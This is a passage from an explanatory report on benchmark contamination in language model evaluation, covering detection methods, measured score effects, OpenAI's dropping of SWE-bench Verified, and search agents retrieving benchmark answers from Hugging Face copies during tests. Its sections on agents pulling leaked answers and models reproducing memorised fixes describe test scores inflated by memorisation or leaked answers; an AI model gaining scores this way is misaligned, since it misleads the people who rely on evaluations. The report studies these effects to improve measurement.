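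This rule works well for complete answers. But a research proof usually builds on earlier lemmas and special cases, and the rule does not require those to be unpublished. A model could have read them in training and supplied only the last step. In the second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. The grades alone do not show how much of each proof was new.

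Partial solutions exist for some problems that people regard as open. The search that found solutions to ten Erdős problems in October 2025 also found partial solutions to 11 others. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, treats contamination with earlier literature as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the model reproduces a known solution. Further along, it combines known techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it.

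The invented Titan question from the earlier sections illustrates how a search for the answer can miss a page that helps solve the question. The rewritten version gives the time that a ball spends in the air on Titan and asks how high the ball would rise on Mars. Suppose a forum post works out that a ball with a 20-second flight on Titan must have left the ground at 13.5 metres per second. A search for the answer, 25 metres on Mars, would not find the post, even though it contains half the solution and the rest is a standard formula.

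A checker can write out the solution in steps and search for the result of each one. If a page gives the step that makes the question hard, the item should count as a hit even if its final answer is nowhere online. First Proof addresses the issue after the test instead, by having thirty referees judge each proof's novelty and the accuracy of its citations as well as its correctness. Two or three referees read each of the 39 submissions, which is far more effort than most benchmark builders can manage.

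### Text that no search engine shows

Some training text never appears in search results. A search engine may show only the title and abstract of a paywalled book or article, while a developer who has licensed the full text can train on all of it. Evidence that a particular benchmark item leaked this way would be in the developer's own files, so the risk is hard for outsiders to measure.

Contamination is better documented in the data that developers prepare for the later stages of training. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and gets rewards for correct answers. Outsiders could find the overlap only because Olmo 3's training data are public, and the Olmo team has since fixed the error. If this happened at a company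 that keeps its data secret, a web search would turn up no sign of it unless the puzzles were also online.

A clean search also does not show who has seen a private benchmark's questions. Balunovic and colleagues point out that the builders of private benchmarks can give some organisations access and not others, and they cite FrontierMath as a case where this happened. Access does not prove that anyone trained on the questions, but it means readers have to rely on agreements between the parties rather than on anything they could check with a search.

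### Testing the model itself

When a search comes back clean, an evaluator can still look for signs of memorisation in the model. One sign is low perplexity, which means that the model finds a text unusually easy to predict. Li (2023), in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, measures it as the average surprise per token:

*P* = −(1/*N*) Σ log₂ *q*(*d*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *q*(*d*ᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. *P* is 2 if the model assigns every token a probability of 1/4, and 4 if it assigns every token 1/16.

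The number means little on its own, because some texts are easier to predict than others. Li therefore compares the benchmark with two sets of texts of the same kind and length, one that the model had probably trained on and one too new for it to have seen. For reading tests based on Wikipedia, the two sets were Wikipedia articles from the training period and articles created in June and July 2023.

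GPT-3 and the larger LLaMA models predicted three reading tests more easily than the new articles, a sign that they had memorised the material. But the comparison covered only the passages, not the questions or answers, so it detects the same kind of overlap that proved harmless when OpenAI's researchers inspected it. Perplexity showed no clear sign of memorisation for a sample of the quizzes behind MMLU. Li suggests this may be because most of the quizzes were PDF files and not part of the training data.

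Finding matched texts is the main practical difficulty. For a benchmark of physics problems, an evaluator would need one set of similar problems that the model has seen and another that it has not. An evaluator who had plenty of unseen problems could use those as the benchmark instead.

*PaCoST* (Zhang, Lin and Wan, 2024) avoids this by using a language model to reword each question for comparison. The model under test answers both versions, then judges whether each answer is correct. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "Yes". If it has memorised the benchmark, it should be more confident in its answers to the original wording.

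A paired *t*-test shows whether the difference is larger than chance would explain:

*t* = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √*n*)

Here *n* is the number of questions. Suppose a fifth of the questions are contaminated and memorisation raises confidence on those by 10 percentage points. The mean difference is then 2 points. If the standard deviation is 20 points, 400 questions give a *t* of 2.0, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 2% of the time. With the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, *t* is 1.4 and the result is not significant at the usual 5% level.

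The method worked well in a controlled test. Zhang and colleagues trained two models on the answers to 1,000 questions from a newly released benchmark. The method flagged those questions for both models and did not flag 400 similar questions that the models had not trained on. A rival method, which asks a model to complete benchmark items, missed the contamination in the trained models and raised false alarms for the original models, which could not have seen the questions.

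The team then tested ten openly available models on six popular benchmarks. Of the 60 combinations, 24 gave a significant result; about three would be expected by chance. Three of the ten models had suspicious results on WinoGrande, although the automated searches described earlier had found almost none of it online. Either those models were trained on the items in a form that the searches missed, or they handled WinoGrande's style of sentence better than the reworded versions, perhaps because its public training set has thousands of sentences in that style.

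The paired test produces one result for a whole benchmark, so it does not show which questions a builder should replace. Zhang and colleagues did not try it on fewer than 100 questions, because small samples are too noisy. Like the perplexity test, it needs probabilities that many companies do not provide for their models. It could also miss near-duplicates, because a model that has trained on many versions of a question may show the same confidence on the original and the rewording.

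Tests that hide part of an item need only the model's replies and can flag individual questions. Reddy and Karmakar ran a web search and two such tests on the same 513 MMLU questions. They hid a wrong answer option in one test and the question's longest word in the other, then asked the model to fill in what was missing. The web search flagged 13.8% of the questions, while the two tests together flagged 72.5% on average across six models.

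The higher figure, which they interpret as strong evidence of memorisation, is probably much too high. They assume that a model without prior exposure would almost never guess the missing text, but context often makes it easy to guess. In the question about the Reuben sandwich, the longest word is "traditional", and plenty of people who had never seen the question would put that word before "Reuben sandwich". DeepSeek-R1's results also look like a scoring problem. The model never restored a hidden word or option exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches, and it got only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions right in a related experiment.

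A test that flags so many questions adds little to a clean search. Suppose again that 20% of the items are contaminated and that the hidden-text tests detect 90% of those. To flag 72.5% of all items, the tests must also flag 68% of the uncontaminated ones. If they flagged an item that had a 9.5% risk of contamination after passing the web search, its risk would rise to about 12%.

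## How much contamination changes scores

A benchmark score is the average of a model's accuracy on contaminated items and its accuracy on the rest, weighted by how many items there are of each kind:

score = (1 − *c*)*a* + *cb*

Here *c* is the share of contaminated items, *a* is the model's accuracy on uncontaminated items and *b* is its accuracy on contaminated ones. If 10% of the items are contaminated and the model gets 50% of uncontaminated items and 90% of contaminated items right, it scores 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90%, or 54%.

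Contamination therefore adds *c*(*b* − *a*) to the score, or 4 points in this example, as long as the contaminated items are no easier than the others. Since *b* cannot exceed 100%, contamination can add at most *c*(1 − *a*). With 10% contamination, this limit is 5 points for a model with a true accuracy of 50% and half a point for one with a true accuracy of 95%.

Contamination can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A would get 60% of unseen items right and model B would get 57%. If B has seen 10% of the benchmark and gets 95% of those items right, it scores 60.8% and overtakes A. If A has seen the same items and also gets 95% of them right, it scores 63.5% and stays ahead by 2.7 points, close to its true lead of 3. Equal contamination raises every score but mostly preserves the ranking. Contamination is seldom equal when one model is newer, because the benchmark has had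 more time to spread online before the newer model was trained.

Finding *b* − *a* is the hard part because nobody can observe how the model would have done on the same item if it had never seen it.

### Comparing clean and dirty items

One way to measure the effect of contamination is to compare a model's accuracy on the clean and dirty subsets of a benchmark. Li and colleagues did this in 2023, using the items their web search had flagged. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows some of these results, and its dirty subsets include only items that appeared online with their answers.

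| Benchmark | Model | Clean items | Dirty items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | Yi 6B | 67.2% | 81.2% | +14.0 |
| C-Eval | Mistral 7B | 47.2% | 46.1% | −1.1 |
| HellaSwag | Llama 2 70B | 77.3% | 84.6% | +7.3 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 70B | 67.6% | 70.9% | +3.3 |
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | 65.0% | 64.6% | −0.4 |

The 14-point gap is the largest that Li and colleagues found on C-Eval, where the average across the five models they tested was about 5 points. They found no consistent gain on MMLU as a whole, although Llama 2 70B scored 8.5 points higher on the dirty items in the humanities. Meta's own analysis had put that gap at 9.8 points.

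The effect on the overall score depends on the share of contaminated items as well as the size of the gap. About 41% of C-Eval's items were online with their answers, so a 14-point gap would add 5.7 points to Yi 6B's score if memorisation caused all of it. Only about 8% of HellaSwag was classed as dirty for Llama 2, so a 7.3-point gap would add about 0.6 points.

The HellaSwag result is also less certain than it looks. The published percentages for the Llama models are consistent with a dirty subset of only 110 items, which would have a margin of error of about 7 points. In another set of results in the paper's appendix, six of the seven basic Llama models did worse on dirty HellaSwag items than on clean ones.

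A score gap too large for chance may still have a cause other than contamination, because dirty items may be easier. People copy popular exam questions more often than obscure ones, and popular questions tend to be about well-known facts. A model trained on a wide range of text that didn't include these questions would still do better on them.

A model that probably wasn't trained on the items can serve as a control. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, Mistral 7B, which was trained mainly on English, did no better on the dirty items, while all three multilingual models did. This counts against the idea that the dirty items are easier for every model. But a model trained on a lot of Chinese text could do better on them because it has learned the relevant facts, even if the questions weren't in its training data, so the comparison doesn't establish whether contamination caused the higher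 scores.

Search errors, by contrast, make the effect of contamination look smaller. In the previous section's worked example, 75% of the items with hits were contaminated, as were 9.5% of the items without hits. If contamination raised accuracy by 40 points on each affected item, the two subsets would differ by only 26 points, because each contains items that belong in the other. A search that missed more near-duplicates would shrink the difference further.

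Some published estimates are based on an assumed effect rather than a comparison of scores. Reddy and Karmakar calculate an "estimated performance gain" of 4 points for MMLU by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and then by 0.4. Because the 0.4 is assumed, the result is not evidence that contamination raised any model's score.

### Writing a fresh test

Another way to measure the effect of contamination is to write new questions that match the old ones and see whether models do worse on them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, GSM1k, which contains 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark.

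People wrote all the new problems without help from language models. To match the difficulty of GSM8K, the team asked for the same mix of short and long solutions and selected problems so that the answers were of similar size. They then checked the match in three ways:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.
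- Two models from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets.

The two sets are so well matched that a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a large drop in accuracy. If anything, the new problems seem slightly easier, which would make any drop look smaller.

The models with the largest drops scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

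The leading models' results do not show that their training data were clean, because a model that can solve 95% of unseen problems could gain at most 5 points from training on every item in GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues think the strongest models had probably learned to do arithmetic. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

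A drop can also have causes other than training on the test items. The probability a model assigns to the text of GSM8K should be higher if the model trained on that text, but this probability had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the size of the drop. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models, whose training data contained a few GSM8K items, showed almost no drop. Developers can fit a model to a benchmark by training it on similar problems, or by keeping the version that scores best on the benchmark.

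Rewording existing questions takes less work than writing a new test. In 2026, Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions to describe people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Across six models, accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points. Two models lost 14.6 points each, and GPT-4o gained 0.6. But recognising something from an indirect description is an extra step, so the new questions may be harder even for a model that has never seen the originals. With only 100 questions, each model's score also has a margin of error of nearly 10 points.

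A more recent test found no drop. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic checked whether the model had memorised CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. Anthropic found most of the question-answer pairs in its training data. It then altered the questions or images of 100 items, aiming to keep the difficulty about the same. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored slightly higher on the altered items. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the test, and the web page *Benchmark Contamination* summarises it.

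This is good evidence that an item can be in the training data and have little effect on the score. It cannot rule out a small effect, because a score on 100 items can easily be several points off and the altered items may be slightly easier. Anthropic left another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, out of its results because its search had found many of that benchmark's images in the training data and equivalent new versions were too hard to make.

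### Does being online predict success?

If models memorise items from the web, they should do better on items with many copies online, but only if the copies existed before the models were trained. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) tested this on programming problems, using two OpenAI models whose training data mostly ended in September 2021. In an earlier informal test, the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the contest site Codeforces, but none of ten recent ones.

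The team collected 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. For each problem, they counted how often its name or number appeared on GitHub, then estimated how well this count predicted the share of test cases that the model's program passed. They adjusted for Codeforces' difficulty ratings so that popular problems would not look memorised just because they were easy.

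For problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of mentions multiplied GPT-4's odds of passing a test case by 1.045. For later problems, the multiplier was 1.000, meaning no association. The effect before the cutoff is small. If the logarithm is natural, a problem with 100 times as many mentions as one with a 50% pass rate would have a pass rate of about 55%.

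The change at the cutoff is the most persuasive evidence. If widely shared problems were easier in some way that the ratings missed, they should still have been easier after September 2021. But newer problems had less time to collect mentions, so their counts varied less, which makes an association harder to detect. The error ranges are also probably too narrow, because the analysis treats test cases as independent even though a program often passes or fails many of them together.

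Other results from Roberts and colleagues support contamination less clearly. A problem's presence on GitHub did not help the models recall its title, though one might expect them to remember the title along with the solution. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles, the multiplier was 1.478 before the cutoff. The models solved none of the later puzzles, so the GitHub count could not have predicted success on them.

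*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) also compares scores by date, but without counting copies. It reports GPT-4o's pass rates on programming tasks in four languages. In Java, the rate was 52.0% on tasks from before the model's cutoff and 32.8% on later ones. In Scala, it fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which have much less code online, it stayed low and steady. Harder tasks alone should have lowered the rates in all four languages, but low rates have less room to fall, so difficulty could still explain part of the difference.

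### Adding test items to the training data

The cleanest way to measure the effect is to add benchmark items to a model's training data on purpose. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues did this with a mix of seven multiple-choice benchmarks in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2025). They randomly assigned items to groups, inserted each group's items a different number of times and kept 10,000 items out of the training data. Because the groups were random, the contaminated items were no easier on average than the held-out ones. They also removed near-duplicates so that training on one item would not reveal the answer to another.

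The table shows the accuracy of four models, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this the Chinchilla amount, after a 2022 model whose developers estimated the best balance between model size and training data.

| Model size | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
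| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the benchmark questions in the training data raised scores by 6 to 16 points. Larger models memorised more from the same number of copies. Among models trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest model's by 20.

More training on other text reduced the gain from contamination. When the smallest model trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, 12 copies of each question added 18 points to its score, but at 15 times that amount they had no measurable effect. In another experiment, all the copies appeared early in training, followed by fresh text. After five Chinchilla amounts of fresh text, the model had lost its advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times.

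The model kept part of its advantage when later training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text. Models remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training, as they might be if many websites had copied a question.

To test a larger model, Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the developers of Olmo 3, and added four copies of each item from four benchmarks to its training data. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had fallen by 87%, to about 2 points.

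These results suggest that a few stray copies of a question have little effect on a modern model's score, because developers now train on far more data than the Chinchilla-optimal amount. OLMo-7B was trained on 17.5 times that amount, and Llama 3 70B on more than 10 times. But nobody has repeated the experiment with a model as large as the leading ones, and larger models memorise more and need more text to forget.

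The team therefore estimated forgetting in very large models from weight decay, a training setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at each step. The share of an early update that remains after many steps is:

*w* = (1 − *γ*₁*λ*)(1 − *γ*₂*λ*)…(1 − *γ*ₜ*λ*)

Here *λ* is the strength of the decay, and *γ*₁ to *γ*ₜ are the learning rates at each step, which control how much the model changes. With a decay strength of 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0003, about 5% of an update is left after 100,000 steps. In the team's experiments, models forgot faster than this formula predicts. With an assumed decay strength, the formula suggests that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. This is a rough estimate, and it does not show that the model forgot copies of benchmark questions in the other 90%.

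All seven benchmarks in these experiments are multiple-choice. Contamination may affect questions that need a written solution differently, because the model has to reproduce many words instead of favouring one option. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, inserted all 5,000 MATH test problems, with solutions, into training data between 0 and 3,162 times. Their models did hardly better with up to 10 copies than with none, but scores jumped to near the maximum at around 100 copies.

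The gains also disappeared when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Even models that had seen 316 copies solved almost none of the altered problems. Having the models choose words more randomly, which companies often do to get more varied replies, cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. A single unexpected word can stop a model from reproducing a memorized solution.

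These models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost no MATH problems without contamination. They could only reproduce memorized solutions, whereas a stronger model might recall the key idea and work out the rest. The finding that contamination helps only with exact copies may therefore not apply to today's leading models.

A single copy of the test set in the training data made its text much easier for the models to predict but did not improve their scores. An evaluator who uses perplexity to detect contamination could therefore be right that a model trained on a benchmark and still have no reason to adjust its score.

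### Contamination late in training

Developers usually finish a model by fine-tuning it on a much smaller set of questions and answers. Test items that leak into this set make up a larger share of the data, and the model trains on less text afterward that could make it forget them.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. One was trained on 15,000 ordinary examples, and the other on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The contaminated version scored 53.3% on average, compared with 42.5% for the clean one.

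Even so, it got only 40% of the 2025 AIME problems right after training on them, up from 21.7%, so accuracy on contaminated items can be far below the 90% in the example at the start of this section. A third version, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, averaged 61.2% without training on the benchmarks, so a large amount of legitimate training helped more than the leaked items did.

Near-duplicates can have a similar effect. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, replacing 500 of them with near-duplicates of items from MuSR, a reasoning test based on short stories. They made four near-duplicates for each of 125 test items and none for the other 125. After ten passes through the data, they compared each model with a version that had trained only on clean examples:

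| Model | Gain on items with near-duplicates | Gain on the other items |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The right-hand column shows that comparing clean and dirty items can understate the effect of contamination. The two halves of the test differed by only 3 to 6 points, although the score on the whole test had risen by 12 to 14 points, because training on close versions of some items also helped the models with the rest.

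Whether that counts as cheating depends on how widely the new skill applies. Olmo 3's accuracy on another test of detective stories stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned the style of MuSR. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test, so the test would be a poor way to detect a modest improvement. In a separate experiment, near-duplicates of MBPP's programming problems also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. That looks more like real learning. The researchers describe such gains as confounded rather than illusory.

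The amount of contamination is uncertain too. Spiesberger and colleagues used 4 near-duplicates per 10,000 examples because they had estimated that rate for MBPP in Olmo 3's data, but they found no near-duplicates of MuSR there. Part of Olmo 3's gain also arose because the clean version's score on the other items fell from 57.4% to 51.0% in the later passes.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

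The most prominent recent dispute about contamination concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Each task asks a model to fix a problem reported in a public software project, and automated tests then check the fix. The original discussions and fixes are on GitHub, so a web search would return a hit for nearly every task.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the tests are faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests require a particular function name that the task never mentions, so they reject fixes that work.

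The other reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they had memorized. For some tasks, each model reproduced details of the original fix or the description. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, gave the exact change to a line of code when asked for a task by its ID.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores, because a model may have memorized a fix that it could also have written unaided. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which is better evidence of an effect on scores. In one of these tasks, which involved the software Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that this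 parameter had been added in about version 4.1 of Django.

The model could have learned the name from Django's public release notes, which describe the change, rather than from a copy of the benchmark. Deleting every copy of SWE-bench from the training data would not have removed those notes. Similarly, the astronomy blog gives the answer to the invented Titan question without posing the question.

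The two faults also make each other worse. If a test accepts only one function name, a model that has memorized the original code has an advantage over a model that codes better but hasn't memorized it. Memorizing the name would help much less if the tests were fairer.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it, but later withdrew that advice. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, leading models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI said it withdrew the recommendation because of the broken tasks, not contamination.

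Anthropic continued to report SWE-bench Verified. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Overview*, another page of the web summary of its system card. Anthropic had a Claude model compare each fix with the original fix and estimate the probability that it came from memory. The estimate went up if a fix repeated distinctive comments, for example, but not if it matched the original only in ways that any competent programmer's fix would. Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the tasks whose estimates were above a cutoff. Claude Mythos Preview kept a large lead however strict the cutoff was.

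Copied fixes are therefore unlikely to explain the 13-point improvement. The check works less well for cases like `edit_only`, where a model may remember one name and write the rest of the fix itself. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, no model could score above 83.6% without it. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 51 of them. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether it remembered details, whether it worked out the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or whether some of the tasks are more solvable than OpenAI's reviewers thought.

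### Minor on average, important in close races

Some researchers and developers regard contamination as a minor problem. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on the results. The experiments by Bordt and colleagues support this view for stray copies of test items in a long training run, and so do the GSM1k results for leading models and Anthropic's test with altered CharXiv items. Contamination can also add little to the overall score on a benchmark if few items are contaminated or models already do well.

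Others believe that contamination makes comparisons between leading models unreliable. Evidence for this view includes SWE-bench Verified, the large effects of test items in fine-tuning data, and Meta's 2024 estimate that contamination may have raised Llama 3's scores by up to 14 points on HellaSwag and 8 on PIQA. Most of the reassuring experiments also used small models or multiple-choice questions, while leading models are now compared on long, difficult tasks.

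The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern score gaps of different sizes. An effect of 2 points hardly matters when a new model improves on an old one by 13, but it can decide the order of models that are nearly tied. *SWE-rebench February Results*, a short news item from 2026, reports that the top six models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of one another, or six to seven of the 500 tasks. A model could go from last to first among the six by remembering the fixes for seven tasks it would otherwise have failed.

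The same item reports a spread of nearly 6 points on SWE-rebench, which uses problems reported on GitHub in January and February 2026. It attributes the wider spread to contamination, but a harder test can also spread models out, especially if faulty tasks hold all of them near 80% on the old one. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so differences of 1.3 points would be weak evidence about which model was better even if every task were clean.

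## How questions become findable after release

A benchmark builder who searches for a question before release can find only what is already online. The release usually puts the question and its reference answer on the web together, so the search results start to go out of date that day.

The rewritten version of the invented Titan question, about how high a ball would rise on Mars, passed all six searches of the hand check. Suppose the builder uploads the benchmark to Hugging Face in March, behind a form where users identify themselves. In April a research group downloads the file and shares its own copy without the form. In May a paper includes the question and answer as an example, and in June someone posts a worked solution on a forum. The builder can delete the original file but not the other three pages.

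Real benchmarks spread in much the same way. When Anthropic tests a model with web access on HLE, it blocks pages that might reveal the answers. It published its list for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, about a year after HLE came out. The list covers Hugging Face and HLE's own website, but also study-help sites, research papers, posts on X and Medium, a Hacker News comment, a Japanese site for programmers and a Chinese news site. Anthropic does not say what each page contains. Some may mention HLE without giving answers, and the study-help sites may have had similar questions before HLE existed.

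Once a search engine lists a copy, any model with web access can retrieve it. Training contamination occurs only when a new model is trained, but the delay can be short. Claude Fable 5.1, whose system card Anthropic published on September 1, 2026, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. A question posted in May could therefore have been in the training data of a model released about four months later.

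### What Perplexity's agents retrieved

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested three of Perplexity's search agents on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They logged the address of every page the agents retrieved, and counted a question as contaminated if any address appeared to belong to a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark.

| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
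|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

The GPQA figures are shares of runs, because each agent answered all 448 questions four times.

The method was a crude match on web addresses. For HLE, it looked for addresses containing both "huggingface" and "hle". It would miss a copy under another name and wrongly count a dataset about athletes, because "athletes" contains "hle". It also ignored every website other than Hugging Face, so the true rates are probably higher.

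On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was about 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every contaminated question correctly and scored about 7 points lower on the rest. That difference was not statistically significant, because each agent had only about 50 contaminated questions. On GPQA, the agents did no better on contaminated questions, and if anything slightly worse.

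Contaminated questions might be easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. This is much better evidence than the first comparison because both runs used the same questions. The team had also chosen the questions by the pages retrieved, regardless of whether the answers were right, so lucky answers in the first run should not explain the drop.

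The effect on a whole benchmark is small. If the 15% means percentage points, leaks affecting 3.4% of HLE questions add about half a point to the overall score. OpenAI's o3 outscored the smaller o4-mini by 2.2 points on HLE, so leaks of this size would not have reversed their order.

Leaks can matter more when only some agents can use them. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspect that several of these agents' tools could not read the site's dataset previews. A comparison with Perplexity's agents would therefore have slightly favoured Perplexity, for a reason unrelated to reasoning or search skill.

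### What a date cutoff separates

Han and colleagues then ran the three benchmarks under five conditions:

| Condition | What the agent could search |
|---|---|
| Default | The whole web |
| No search | Nothing |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything except Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face only | Nothing except Hugging Face |
| Date cutoff | Pages dated at least one day before the benchmark's release |

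Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE and more than doubled it on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of these gains.

The date cutoff is the most informative condition because it separates the gain from pages published before the release from the gain from later pages. If an agent scores 8% without search, 18% with the cutoff and 24% with the whole web, the earlier pages added 10 points and the later ones added 6.

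The 6 points could come from copies of the questions, papers that quote them and discussions of the answers. Some could come from legitimate new pages, such as a clearer explanation of the topic. The 10 points could come from ordinary research, which HLE allows, or from questions that were already searchable when they were written, though HLE's filters should have removed most of these.

Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were consistently lower with the cutoff than with the whole web, most clearly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE. They were still well above the scores without search. Pages from after the release therefore seem to have helped, but older pages helped too.

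The result depends on accurate page dates. Perplexity's filter uses the date information it has for each page, and undated pages may get through. If an undated forum thread gives an answer, the agent can still find it, which makes the leak look smaller than it is. In the example, if 2 of the 6 points came from undated pages, the agent would score 20% with the cutoff and the leak would look like 4 points.

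The date filter can also remove pages it should keep. If a website redesign gives an old page a new date, the filter may remove it, and the leak then looks larger than it is because the agent has lost information it was entitled to use. The filter can also let an answer through if someone adds it to an old page that keeps its original date. An agent that searched only a stored crawl from before the benchmark's release would avoid most of these errors, though someone would first have to build an index of the crawl.

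GPQA scores hardly changed under any of the five conditions. Han and colleagues conclude that the agents could answer most of its questions without the web. That is probably right, but the models behind the agents may have either understood the science or memorised the questions, which had been public since 2023. Search would add little in both cases. The overall score also hid some contamination. When the team blocked Hugging Face, Sonar Deep Research did worse on the GPQA questions whose copies it had retrieved.

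### When the page contains the answer

A dataset's address does not prove that an agent saw an answer, and answers can leak from any site. In a study from June 2026, Wang and colleagues therefore looked at what the pages contained. They tested Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent whose searches and reasoning are open to inspection, on 6,803 medical and scientific questions. They used a separate method to detect each of their three degrees of leakage:

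- For results that only reveal the benchmark, they compared page addresses with a list of dataset sites, exam-preparation sites and benchmark names.
- For pages with the question but no answer, they measured the longest run of text that the page shared with the question, as a fraction of the question's length.
- For pages with both, they asked a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, whether the page had the exact question paired with its answer.

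People then checked the language model's verdicts. On the MedQA benchmark, about 95% of its hits were correct. On part of the Medbullets benchmark, every hit was correct, but the model found only 83% of the leaks people had identified.

The table counts the questions for which the agent retrieved a page with the answer.

| Benchmark | Year | Questions | Answer retrieved | Score without search | Score with search |
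|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2020 | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 2021 | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2022 | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2025 | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 2025 | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 2025 | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.2% | 76.2% |

MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which exam-preparation sites republish widely. This republication probably contributes more to leakage than a benchmark's age does, since MedQA is older and leaked far less.

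The agent got 95% of MedMCQA's leaked questions right and 85% of the rest. If the two groups are equally hard, the leaks added about 2.4 points to its score. Search raised the score by almost 15 points, so most of the gain must have come from other sources, such as ordinary medical references.

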